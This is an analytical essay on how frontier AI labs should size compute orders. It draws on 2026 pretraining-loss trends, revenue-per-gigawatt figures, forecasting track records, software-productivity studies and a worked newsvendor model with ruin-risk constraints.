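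The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so each lab has sped up only once. Perhaps Anthropic was later in applying RL on a large scale. The difference matters for compute orders because progress could accelerate again if AI is speeding up research, whereas a one-time speedup from RL would give no reason to expect another.

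### The loss curves of 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki argued that labs should use pretraining loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, to compare their models and set shared safety limits. OpenAI tested each of its models on the same set of its own code, kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

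Two days later, METR published its analysis. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the OpenAI models, plotted against their release dates. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model. METR now estimates that the loss is falling four to ten times as fast as before, depending on how one draws the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

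Both numbers look odd against the 2020 exponent. If training compute tripled every year and nothing else changed, a loss of 0.9 would fall by about 0.05 in a year. Before 2026, OpenAI's loss fell less than half as fast. To cut its loss by 0.156 in one year through compute alone, OpenAI would have needed about 45 times the compute, and no lab is increasing its compute nearly that fast.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, offers an explanation that doesn't require a lasting change. OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years while its research and its supply of chips kept growing. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated ideas and spare compute almost at once. Brockman described the model from that period as two years of research coming to fruition together.

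A simple calculation supports this reading. If compute had tripled every year after GPT-4, the loss would have fallen from GPT-4's 0.91 to between 0.75 and 0.77 in three to three and a half years. OpenAI reached about 0.76 in roughly that time, so the loss may have stood still and then caught up with its old trend. This is only a rough check, since Kaplan and colleagues measured the exponent on web text. It also attributes the whole drop to compute, though better methods should have lowered the loss further.

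Several other problems limit what anyone can conclude from the curve. It rests on 13 models and a small set of test code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for this. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts it. The loss also doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index bends upward in early 2026. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use long answers, and that this skill can raise scores while the loss stays the same.

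Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also led the 2020 paper. He published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but Techkoll reports that he also observed that large-scale RL greatly improved models while barely changing their loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's because Anthropic's loss had never stopped falling.

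Both labs' charts show dates on the horizontal axis. Raschka asks for the same plot against the compute used in training, which is what a buyer of compute would most like to see. Without it, an outsider can see that pretraining is still improving but can't tell how much of OpenAI's improvement came from bigger runs. If the 2020 exponent held, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about seven times the compute, or a little under two years if compute tripled each year. Machines that a lab orders today would arrive at about that time.

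### More compute or better methods

Better methods let a lab reach the same loss with less compute, so researchers express them as a multiplier on compute. A technique that halves the compute needed has the same effect as doubling the size of the training run. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Anson Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. If a lab also tripled its compute each year, its effective compute would grow about 8.5-fold a year, and roughly half the progress would come from better methods and half from added compute.

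Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the gains from better data and better model designs. They took the best public model recipe and the best public text collection from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data gave the same improvement as 12 times the compute, and better model designs gave the same improvement as 3.7 times. Together, the gains were equivalent to about 44 times the compute over six years, or just under a doubling each year.

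Their largest runs were around two million times smaller than GPT-4's estimated training run, and Patel and Han give reasons to expect different results at full size. A small model can't hold much information, so choosing its training text carefully matters more. They also think model research contributed mainly by making larger runs possible, because it prevented the failures that occur when a lab trains across many thousands of chips. An efficiency multiplier doesn't capture this contribution.

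Compute and methods are also hard to separate because many techniques help more as training runs grow, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his made-up example, one technique is worth 1.1 times the compute in a small run and 4 times in a run 100,000 times larger, which gives the lab with the larger run an effective advantage of more than 360,000 times. Researchers also need compute to find such techniques, because they have to test them at scale. Dylan Patel estimates that experiments take about half of a leading lab's compute, which suggests that labs know this.

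The evidence supports a mixture of larger runs and better methods as the source of progress. If progress came only from larger runs, the lab with the most compute would have the best model, and ordering early would be the only way to get there. If it came only from better methods, a lab could wait, because each month of research would make its existing machines more productive. Ideas, unlike chips, also spread to rivals through published papers and researchers who change jobs, so a lab that pays for experiments gives some of the benefit to rivals that didn't. The mixture makes a large order worth more than the scaling law alone implies, but it makes the resulting lead shorter.

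### How long a lead lasts

How far ahead extra chips put a lab depends on how fast effective compute grows. If every lab's effective compute grows 8.5-fold a year and all labs know the same methods, a lab with twice its rival's compute is about four months ahead. By OpenAI's figures, it had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 against Anthropic's 1.4 GW, which on the same assumptions is a lead of less than two months. Faster growth shortens the lead, so if effective compute grew 45-fold a year, a lab with twice the compute would be only about two months ahead.

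A short lead leaves little time to earn back the cost of a model. Say a lab spends $5 billion on training and sells the model for a year. It earns $1 billion a month after running costs until a rival matches the model, then $200 million a month because it has to cut its prices. With a six-month lead, it earns $7.2 billion over the year and makes a profit of $2.2 billion. With a three-month lead, it earns $4.8 billion and loses $200 million.

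Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be the rivals that matter most for prices. Once such a model is good enough for a job, any company with chips can sell the service, and competition pushes the price toward the cost of running it. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, as measured by its index. Models can be closer on standard tests than in practical work, and many businesses pay more for reliability or for a product their staff already use, so a lab's commercial lead can outlast its lead on tests.

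Makers of open-weight models can keep improving them without matching the leaders' pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) compared older and newer open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss. At a given loss, scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. About half the progress therefore came from work after pretraining, which a lab can do without a giant training run. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models.

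The owner of a large fleet of chips is less exposed to these risks than the maker of a single model, because the chips can run whichever model is best, and even cheap open-weight models need compute. A lab that loses its lead can still use its chips to sell cheaper services, but the margin may not cover what it committed to pay for the chips.

### What a cut in spending would do

The same accounting gives a rough idea of what would happen if money became scarce. The table measures pace by how quickly the loss falls in percentage terms. It assumes that a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year as chips improve, and that better methods normally add a 2.8-fold gain:

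| Spending on compute | Yearly gain from methods | Growth in effective compute | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows so that compute triples | 2.8-fold | 8.5-fold | 100% |
| Stays flat | 2.8-fold | 3.7-fold | about 60% |
| Stays flat, with fewer experiments | 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold | a little over a third |
| Halves for a year, with fewer experiments | 1.7-fold | 1.1-fold | almost nothing |

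Progress can slow even if spending only levels off, because the present pace depends on rising spending. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on whether researchers can keep finding better methods with less compute for experiments, which nobody has measured at a frontier lab.

A lab short of cash would probably cut research first. Suppose it splits 100 units of compute evenly between customers and research and has to give up 20. If it takes all 20 from research, research falls from 50 units to 30, so losing 20% of total compute cuts research compute by 40%.

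OpenAI's models kept improving in the years its pretraining stood still, but this doesn't show that labs can slow down without harm. OpenAI was still spending more on compute each year, and it had a cheap substitute in RL, which had barely begun. A lab that cut its spending in 2027 would have to find another substitute. Ivanov's result suggests that if pretraining alone stopped improving, progress might continue at about half speed, but the lab would still need money for everything else.

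A lab that stopped ordering compute today would keep receiving machines for a year or two because of lead times, and its models would keep improving for some time after that. Investors could misread this continued progress as proof that the cut had done no harm. If only one lab held its compute flat while its rivals tripled theirs, it would be about six months behind after a year, assuming methods spread freely. If all the labs held back, none would lose ground to the others, but open-weight developers could catch up with the frontier, which would be moving more slowly.

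Bengio and colleagues think progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A spending cut would do the most damage in the last case, because the labs would have less compute to run the AI systems doing that research.

If a lab cut spending and later restored it, some of the lost progress might return quickly. Larsen and colleagues analyze a cap on pretraining and warn that labs would keep discovering better methods they couldn't use, then leap ahead when the cap was lifted. Labs would also keep discovering methods during a spending cut, but they wouldn't accumulate the machines to use them. A lab that had only moved chips from research to customers could move them back within weeks, while one that had canceled a data center would need years to replace it.

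## Does revenue follow compute?

Better models pay for new data centers only if customers buy enough of them. OpenAI's argument that they will relies heavily on its own history. In January 2026 Friar wrote that the company's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute", and gave the figures in the first three columns:

| Year | Compute | Run-rate revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
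|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

The measure in the last column has become a rule of thumb. In a 2026 podcast interview, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested to Friar that a gigawatt brings OpenAI about $10 billion a year, and she did not dispute the figure, according to Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*.

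Three years of data make a weak test, though, because any two quantities that both triple each year keep a constant ratio, whether or not one causes the other. A gigawatt of chips did much more computing in 2025 than in 2023, and the price of a given level of AI fell steeply, but the cost of a gigawatt stayed about the same. The table therefore compares revenue with something close to spending on compute, and any company that spends on compute in proportion to its revenue would show a constant ratio in the last column.

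### Three explanations for one ratio

Perhaps OpenAI had more willing customers than it could serve, so each new gigawatt was fully used and brought in another $10 billion in revenue. Altman made a similar argument on a podcast in late 2025, saying that revenue might fall short of forecasts if OpenAI couldn't get enough computing capacity (Fortune, 2025).

Alternatively, OpenAI may have forecast its sales and bought the compute to match, in which case extra machines would have stood idle. Friar's post supports this account too, since it describes revenue as funding the next wave of compute. But much of the capacity OpenAI used in 2025 must have been ordered a year or two earlier, so its forecasts would have had to be accurate. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said on the same podcast that OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen. A company that keeps beating its plans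 should run short of machines, unless it can rent more at short notice.

The remaining possibility is that better models drove both revenue and compute. A strong model attracts customers and persuades investors and cloud companies to pay for data centers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 took its run-rate revenue to $1 billion the next year. It's hard to see how more chips alone could have raised revenue that much with GPT-3.

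These explanations can all be partly true, but average revenue per gigawatt doesn't show a buyer of compute what the next gigawatt will earn. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research, so the half that served customers earned a little over $20 billion per gigawatt. The table doesn't show whether more customers were waiting for capacity. If they were, another gigawatt used only to serve them would have brought in about $20 billion a year, well above the roughly $13 billion it cost to rent, but otherwise it would have brought in nothing.

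### Evidence that could separate them

| What to look for | If capacity limits sales | If the lab buys to match its forecast | If better models drive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationing and outages | Frequent | Occasional, after a poor forecast | Clustered after a successful release |
| Prices | Steady or rising | Falling about as fast as costs | High for the best model, falling for the rest |
| Idle capacity | None | A small reserve | Appears when a model disappoints |
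| Jumps in revenue | After new data centers open | Before new data centers open | After new models come out |

Compute really was rationed, as OpenAI's diversion of research machines and Anthropic's outages showed. Friar said in the podcast interview that OpenAI still wouldn't have enough compute in 2026.

Prices give a more mixed picture. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, while it charged double for a faster mode of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 20% saving from its rewritten serving software would explain the cut for Terra but falls far short of explaining the one for Luna. After an 80% cut, customers have to use Luna five times as much to bring in the same revenue, which takes four times the compute even with the 20% saving. A company with no spare machines would be unlikely to encourage that much use, unless Luna used very little compute to begin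 with or had become far cheaper to run than the average. OpenAI may have been short of machines for its best model while competing on price with its lower-end models.

Labs don't publish how much of their capacity sits idle, which would be the most useful number, so outsiders have to compare when revenue and compute grew. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July 2026. If its capacity grew at the fourfold annual pace that Epoch AI estimates for its compute spending, it had a little more than doubled by then, and revenue per gigawatt had roughly tripled. You and Bye link the surge to coding agents, which became good enough for many more customers around the release of Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's revenue looks higher relative to OpenAI's because Anthropic books the full price when customers buy through a cloud platform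 and OpenAI books only its own share, but this difference can't explain a sevenfold rise in seven months.

The best test would be a sudden increase in capacity unrelated to a new model. Anthropic's rental of a SpaceX data center in the spring is fairly close to that. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly 50% a month in the first quarter and by a little over 20% a month from early April to the end of July. The monthly gain rose from about $7 billion to about $9 billion. Easing the shortage therefore didn't restore the earlier growth rate, though it may have helped sustain the dollar gains. Anthropic also improved its models over those months, which makes the effect of the added capacity harder to isolate.

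OpenAI's 2026 results are harder to explain by a compute shortage alone. The company had more compute than Anthropic but missed several monthly sales targets as Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses, according to a Wall Street Journal account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Journal also wrote that Friar had warned colleagues about paying for future compute contracts. Altman and Friar called the claims "ridiculous" (Fortune, 2026).

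OpenAI's revenue then rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, as customers took up newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. It then stalled for two months at a run-rate of about $50 billion. Capacity that triples every year grows by about 30% in a quarter and 20% in two months. If OpenAI's capacity grew at roughly that pace, revenue grew faster than capacity in the summer and more slowly in the autumn.

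Most plausibly, compute limits how much a lab can sell, and the quality of its models mostly determines whether it reaches that limit. Friar is probably right that OpenAI would have earned more in 2025 with more compute, but her figures are a poor guide to how much revenue a gigawatt of compute will generate in 2028.

### How well forecasters have predicted AI revenue

A lab that orders compute on the assumption that the trend will continue is betting on a revenue forecast, and there are now enough past forecasts to check. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, mostly about what AI would be able to do. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders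 were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18.

Revenue forecasts mostly erred in the same direction. AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI later compared their answers with the outcome. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, took the same survey and graded her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress, included revenue figures for a fictional leading lab, and the group reviewed the first of them in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) extended OpenAI's growth trend.

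| Forecaster | Run-rate revenue of | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey (median) | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Ajeya Cotra | the same | $17 billion | about $30.5 billion |
| *AI 2027* | leading lab, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI, end of 2025 | over $20 billion | over $20 billion |
| *AI 2027* | leading lab, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
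| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Todd | frontier labs, end of 2026 | $225 billion | about $120 billion in late November |

Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted only about half the revenue that arrived, even though half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many also assumed revenue would double or triple each year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19 billion.

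Extrapolating past revenue growth predicted 2025 revenue better than people's judgment did, but in 2026 it gave too low a figure for Anthropic and too high a figure for OpenAI. In early 2026 Epoch AI fitted growth of 3.4 times a year for OpenAI and 10 times for Anthropic. Continuing those trends from the end of 2025 gives Anthropic about $34 billion at the end of July, roughly half of what it was earning, and OpenAI about $61 billion at the end of November, a fifth too high. The labs' internal plans weren't much better. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold at most. Both had exceeded those figures by the summer or autumn, although OpenAI had by then raised its target and was missing the new one by nearly 20%.

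The forecasts in the table all cover the same two or three companies over the same two years, and one surprise, the success of coding agents, accounts for several of the misses. So the rows aren't separate pieces of evidence that forecasters are too cautious.

### When an exponential bends

A growing business can follow an exponential for years and then turn out to have been on an S-curve, which looks the same at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling. Suppose revenue starts at $2 billion and at first triples every year. If the market can't exceed $500 billion, revenue after *t* years is 500 / (1 + 249 × 3^(−*t*)) billion dollars:

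| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a $500 billion ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| 2 | $18 billion | $17 billion |
| 3 | $54 billion | $49 billion |
| 4 | $162 billion | $123 billion |
| 5 | $486 billion | $247 billion |
| 6 | $1,458 billion | $373 billion |

In year 3 the two curves differ by 9%, and nobody outside the labs measures revenue precisely enough to tell them apart. For the summer of 2026, You and Bye put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion, while Axios (2026) reported an estimate of about $120 billion. A forecaster who had extended the exponential each year would have a nearly perfect record in year 3, but a lab that relied on that forecaster and ordered compute to arrive two years later would have half the customers it expected.

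Statistical tests for a change in the growth rate don't help much either. In early 2026, Epoch AI fitted trend lines and found moderate evidence that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025. Anthropic then more than tripled its revenue in a single quarter.

You and Bye suggest viewing revenue growth as a stack of S-curves. ChatGPT began one and coding agents began another, and the next depends on whether models cross a further threshold, such as handling large projects alone or doing most office work. They also calculate that revenue growing tenfold every two years would match the whole world economy in about six years. Growth will therefore almost certainly slow within that time unless AI transforms the economy first, but we can't tell from past growth when it will slow.

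Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found no company that had gone from about $10 billion of revenue to $100 billion in three years. Seven American companies had done it within ten years, with median growth of 1.3 times a year. Only three companies had ever more than doubled their revenue in a year from above $10 billion. Nvidia did so twice, while the drug maker Gilead and the gas exporter Cheniere stalled and shrank afterward. Anthropic's revenue has since gone from $9 billion to $65 billion in seven months. Past cases were a bad guide to that jump, but they may still be a reasonable guide to what happens once growth slows.

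A forecast has to include the chance that the trend breaks, which an interval fitted to past data leaves out. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's growth was only 3.3 to 3.6 times a year, and it warned that this covered only statistical noise. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of the chance that a trend continues. If something has happened in all of *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The two labs' combined revenue has at least tripled in each of the four years from 2023 to 2026, so the rule gives a 5/6 chance that it does so again in 2027. If it does, the chance for 2028 is 6/7, which makes the chance of both 71%.

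If a break means that growth falls to 1.3 times a year, the forecast for two years ahead is a 71% chance of nine times today's revenue, a 12% chance of about four times, and a 17% chance of less than twice. A lab that ordered nine times its current compute would then have a 29% chance of filling less than half its machines. The rule doesn't take into account what people know about AI, so a forecaster should adjust these numbers up or down and explain why. But four years without a break don't justify treating the chance of one as zero.

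Cotra's forecast for December 2026 is a good model of how to state the result. She forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, defined as December revenue times twelve. Her median was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. The upper figure is five times the lower one for a forecast only one year ahead, and a lab ordering compute has to look two or three years ahead.

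### How fast customers can absorb AI

Revenue forecasts also depend on how fast AI spreads through the economy, which Amodei gives as his main reason for ordering compute cautiously. After the World Economic Forum in January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, also described a mismatch between what AI can do and the shallow way most companies use it (Estrada, 2026, *There’s a ‘mismatch’ between AI’s abilities and the value companies are capturing*). OpenAI's heaviest users consume seven times as much as its average user. Friar said the finance chiefs she met were convinced AI was inevitable but wanted a return on the money, clean data and simpler systems before deploying it.

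This explanation is convenient for sellers because it attributes the shortfall to customers rather than the product. The best independent evidence, which comes from software development, partly supports it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was mostly free of AI. Autocomplete raised commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

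The gains shrank at each step toward a finished product. Developers with all the tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four large app stores, new apps became more common, but total use of them did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues blame the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. A simplified version with a single step shows how strong the effect is. If code and human effort count equally, finished output is

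output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at one unit and effort stays fixed, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by 26%.

Demand for compute rises with the amount of code that models write, so it can grow enormously while customers' output barely changes. But that output limits what customers can afford to pay. Take a company that spends $10 million a year on developers and values their work at what it costs. If AI raised their output by 180%, the gain would be worth $18 million a year. If it raised their output by 30%, the gain would be worth $3 million, and the company would lose money by spending more than that on AI. A lab that forecasts revenue from the coding figures could therefore expect six times as much as its customers will keep paying once their finance chiefs check the results.

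The study can't measure quality directly, and it leaves out software that businesses write for their own use, which is presumably where much of the labs' coding revenue comes from. The bottleneck may also ease. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer suggests smaller teams, with more people moved to the later stages. Better models could take over some of the reviewing. These changes happen more slowly than model releases, and buying more chips does little to speed them up.

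AI use still has plenty of room to spread. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* reports that by early 2025 programmers relied on AI for 29% of new code in the United States, up from 5% in 2022, and for 12% in China. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which covers the same research, reports that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, and that only experienced programmers gained. Those figures predate the agents that set off the 2026 surge. People also use AI more as they get used to it. OpenAI says its customers send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, although on a flat subscription the extra messages raise its costs but not its revenue.

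According to You and Bye, revenue would probably keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because many customers have yet to adopt existing models. That makes demand less likely to collapse permanently and more likely to arrive late.

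## What it costs to order too much or too little

However good a lab's demand forecast is, the right amount of compute to order also depends on what it costs to have too much or too little.

### The newsvendor model

The standard tool for this kind of choice is the newsvendor model. A newspaper seller has to buy papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one, and can't sell the leftovers the next day. The economist Francis Edgeworth studied a version of the problem in 1888, when he asked how much cash a bank should hold to meet withdrawals.

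Let *U* be the profit the seller misses by being one paper short, and *O* the loss on one paper too many. F(*K*) is the probability that *K* papers are enough to meet demand. If the seller already has *K* papers, one more will go unsold with probability F(*K*) and will sell with probability 1 − F(*K*). Buying it pays on average as long as

(1 − F(*K*)) × *U* > F(*K*) × *O*

Each extra paper is less likely to sell than the one before, so at some point the two sides become equal. The seller should stop there, where

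F(*K*) = *U* / (*U* + *O*)

The fraction on the right is the critical ratio. For a newspaper that costs $1 and sells for $4, *U* is $3, *O* is $1 and the ratio is 3/4, so the seller should buy enough to meet demand on three days out of four. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) uses the formula as its introductory example for planning scientific work across several computing facilities.

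A newspaper seller who never sells out is buying too many papers. Similarly, an occasional shortage of compute doesn't prove that a lab ordered too little.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Demand is measured by the cost of the compute needed to serve it, and the lab's median forecast, *M*, is $100 billion for the year the machines arrive. Demand is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.69, and e^0.69 is about 2, so demand has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling between half of *M* and twice *M*. This forecast is fairly narrow. Its 80th percentile is 3.2 times its 20th, while Ajeya Cotra's 80th percentile for revenue one year ahead was five times her 20th.

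If each dollar of used compute earns $2, a lab misses $1 of profit for each unit it is short and loses the $1 it paid for each unit it doesn't use. The critical ratio is 1/2, so the lab should order *M*. If each dollar earns $3, each missing unit costs $2 in profit and the ratio is 2/3. The order that covers demand two times out of three is then about 1.35*M* on this distribution.

| Order | Chance of a loss, at $2 per dollar | Average profit, at $2 per dollar | Average profit, at $3 per dollar |
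|---|---|---|---|
| $64 billion | 5% | $54 billion | $113 billion |
| $100 billion | 16% | $62 billion | $143 billion |
| $135 billion | 28% | $56 billion | $151 billion |
| $200 billion | 50% | $21 billion | $132 billion |

Average profit changes slowly near the best order. At $2 per dollar, ordering a third too much or too little lowers the lab's average profit by only 10% to 15%, but it greatly changes the chance of losing money.

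OpenAI's 2025 figures imply about $1.50 of revenue for each dollar of compute that served customers, while Dylan Patel's estimates for Anthropic in 2026 imply more than $3. With the forecast above, a lab earning $1.50 per dollar of such compute should order about 0.74*M*, and a lab earning $4 should order about 1.6*M*.

These orders are based only on the sale the lab loses today. In April 2026, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that Anthropic's usage limits and outages were pushing some business clients to competitors. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Suppose a quarter of the customers a lab turns away never return, and each would have brought in $1 of profit a year for four more years. Then each unit short costs another $1. At $2 of revenue per dollar of compute, the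 cost of being one unit short becomes $2, the critical ratio rises to 2/3, and the best order is again 1.35*M*.

By the same method, a lab should order twice its median forecast only if it loses a little over $5 on each unit it is short for every $1 it loses on each unit too many. Someone who wants to order that much has to believe either that customers are very profitable and hard to win back or that the median forecast is too low.

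### The risk of ruin

Maximizing average profit is a less sensible goal for a lab than for a newspaper seller, who can make up Monday's loss on Tuesday. A lab places very large orders only a few times, and one bad outcome can end the company.

Let *R* be the money that the lab can afford to lose, including whatever its investors would certainly add. If it orders *K*, earns $2 per dollar of used compute and meets a lower demand *D*, it loses *K* − 2*D*, and it fails if that is more than *R*. To keep the chance of ruin at 5%, the lab must survive a demand so low that there is only a 5% chance of anything lower. In the example that is 0.32*M*, so the largest safe order is

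*K* = 2 × 0.32*M* + *R* = 0.64*M* + *R*

A lab with no reserves can therefore order $64 billion. To order the 1.35*M* that seemed best after counting lost customers, it needs reserves of about 0.71*M*, or $71 billion. Under Amodei's slightly looser rule of surviving the 10th-percentile scenario, it could order 0.83*M* plus its reserves.

If a shortage loses the lab only the immediate sale, the safe order of $64 billion gives up $8 billion of average profit, which is a small sacrifice for cutting the chance of a loss from 16% to 5%. If a shortage also loses future business, the safe order is worth almost $40 billion less than the best one. Supporters of the compute-first strategy and its cautious critics mostly disagree about how much future business a shortage would lose.

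Two labs can therefore agree about demand and rightly order different amounts. Suppose both expect median demand of $100 billion and would ideally order $135 billion of compute. A lab with $80 billion in reserves should order that much, but a lab with $10 billion should stop at $74 billion. Google and Meta can use profits from their other businesses in the same way as reserves. A lab may order a lot only because it has rich backers, or order little without doubting the technology.

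Research spending widens the gap between the best order and the safe one. A lab that earns $3 on each dollar of compute for customers would ideally order $135 billion of it, whether or not it also owes $50 billion for research machines. But the research bill adds to what the lab owes in a bad year, so the reserves it needs to order that much safely rise from just under $40 billion to almost $90 billion. Stopping the research wouldn't help, because the lab would still owe for the machines.

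A longer lead time has a similar effect. If a lab misjudges its growth rate and the error repeats in a second year, the standard deviation doubles to 1.38. With a critical ratio of 2/3, the best order rises to 1.81*M* because very high demand is more likely. Very low demand is also more likely, so the safe order for a lab without reserves falls to 0.21*M*. Wider uncertainty therefore supports a larger order only at a lab with large reserves.

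### Ways out of a bad order

The basic model assumes that unused compute is worthless, that a lab can't get more at short notice and that it must pay for everything it ordered. The table relaxes one assumption at a time, for a lab that earns $2 per dollar of used compute and loses no future business:

| What the lab can do | Best order | Largest safe order with no reserves | Average profit at the best order |
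|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 billion | $64 billion | $62 billion |
| Use spare compute for research worth half its cost | $135 billion | $64 billion | $76 billion, counting the research |
| Rent out spare compute at half its cost | $135 billion | $96 billion | $76 billion |
| Rent extra compute at a 50% premium | $74 billion | $64 billion | $88 billion |
| Cancel unneeded compute for a quarter of its cost | $179 billion | $161 billion | $89 billion |

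Using spare machines for research and renting them out each halve the cost of ordering one unit too many, so both lead to the same best order. But only renting brings in cash, so a lab that plans to fall back on research can justify a larger order without being any safer financially.

The lab can also move compute from research to customers when demand is higher than it expected. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how a lab divides its machines, limits the share that can serve customers. It also assumes that the value customers get from compute rises with its square root, so four times the compute is worth only twice as much, and the last unit is worth half the average. If revenue followed the same curve, a lab earning an average of $2 per dollar spent on compute would earn only $1 on its last dollar, which just covers the cost. The newsvendor model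 leaves out this decline because it assumes that every unit sells at the same price. A lab that has to cut prices to fill its machines should order less than the critical ratio suggests.

The best order is smaller when the lab can rent extra machines at short notice. If it can always rent them for $1.50 per dollar of ordinary compute, each dollar of compute it didn't order in advance costs it only an extra 50 cents. It can order $74 billion, then rent more if demand is higher, and still serve everyone. This is the best protection for a lab with small reserves, provided that machines are available to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of renting an H100 for a year rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, and that on-demand chips sold out. If short-term capacity is available only half the time, the best order rises from $74 billion to $88 billion.

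A lab with spare compute may also be unable to rent it out at a good price. The $96 billion in the table is based on renting it out at half its cost. If demand for AI is weak everywhere and the rent falls to a tenth of the cost, the largest safe order drops to $68 billion, hardly more than with no rental market.

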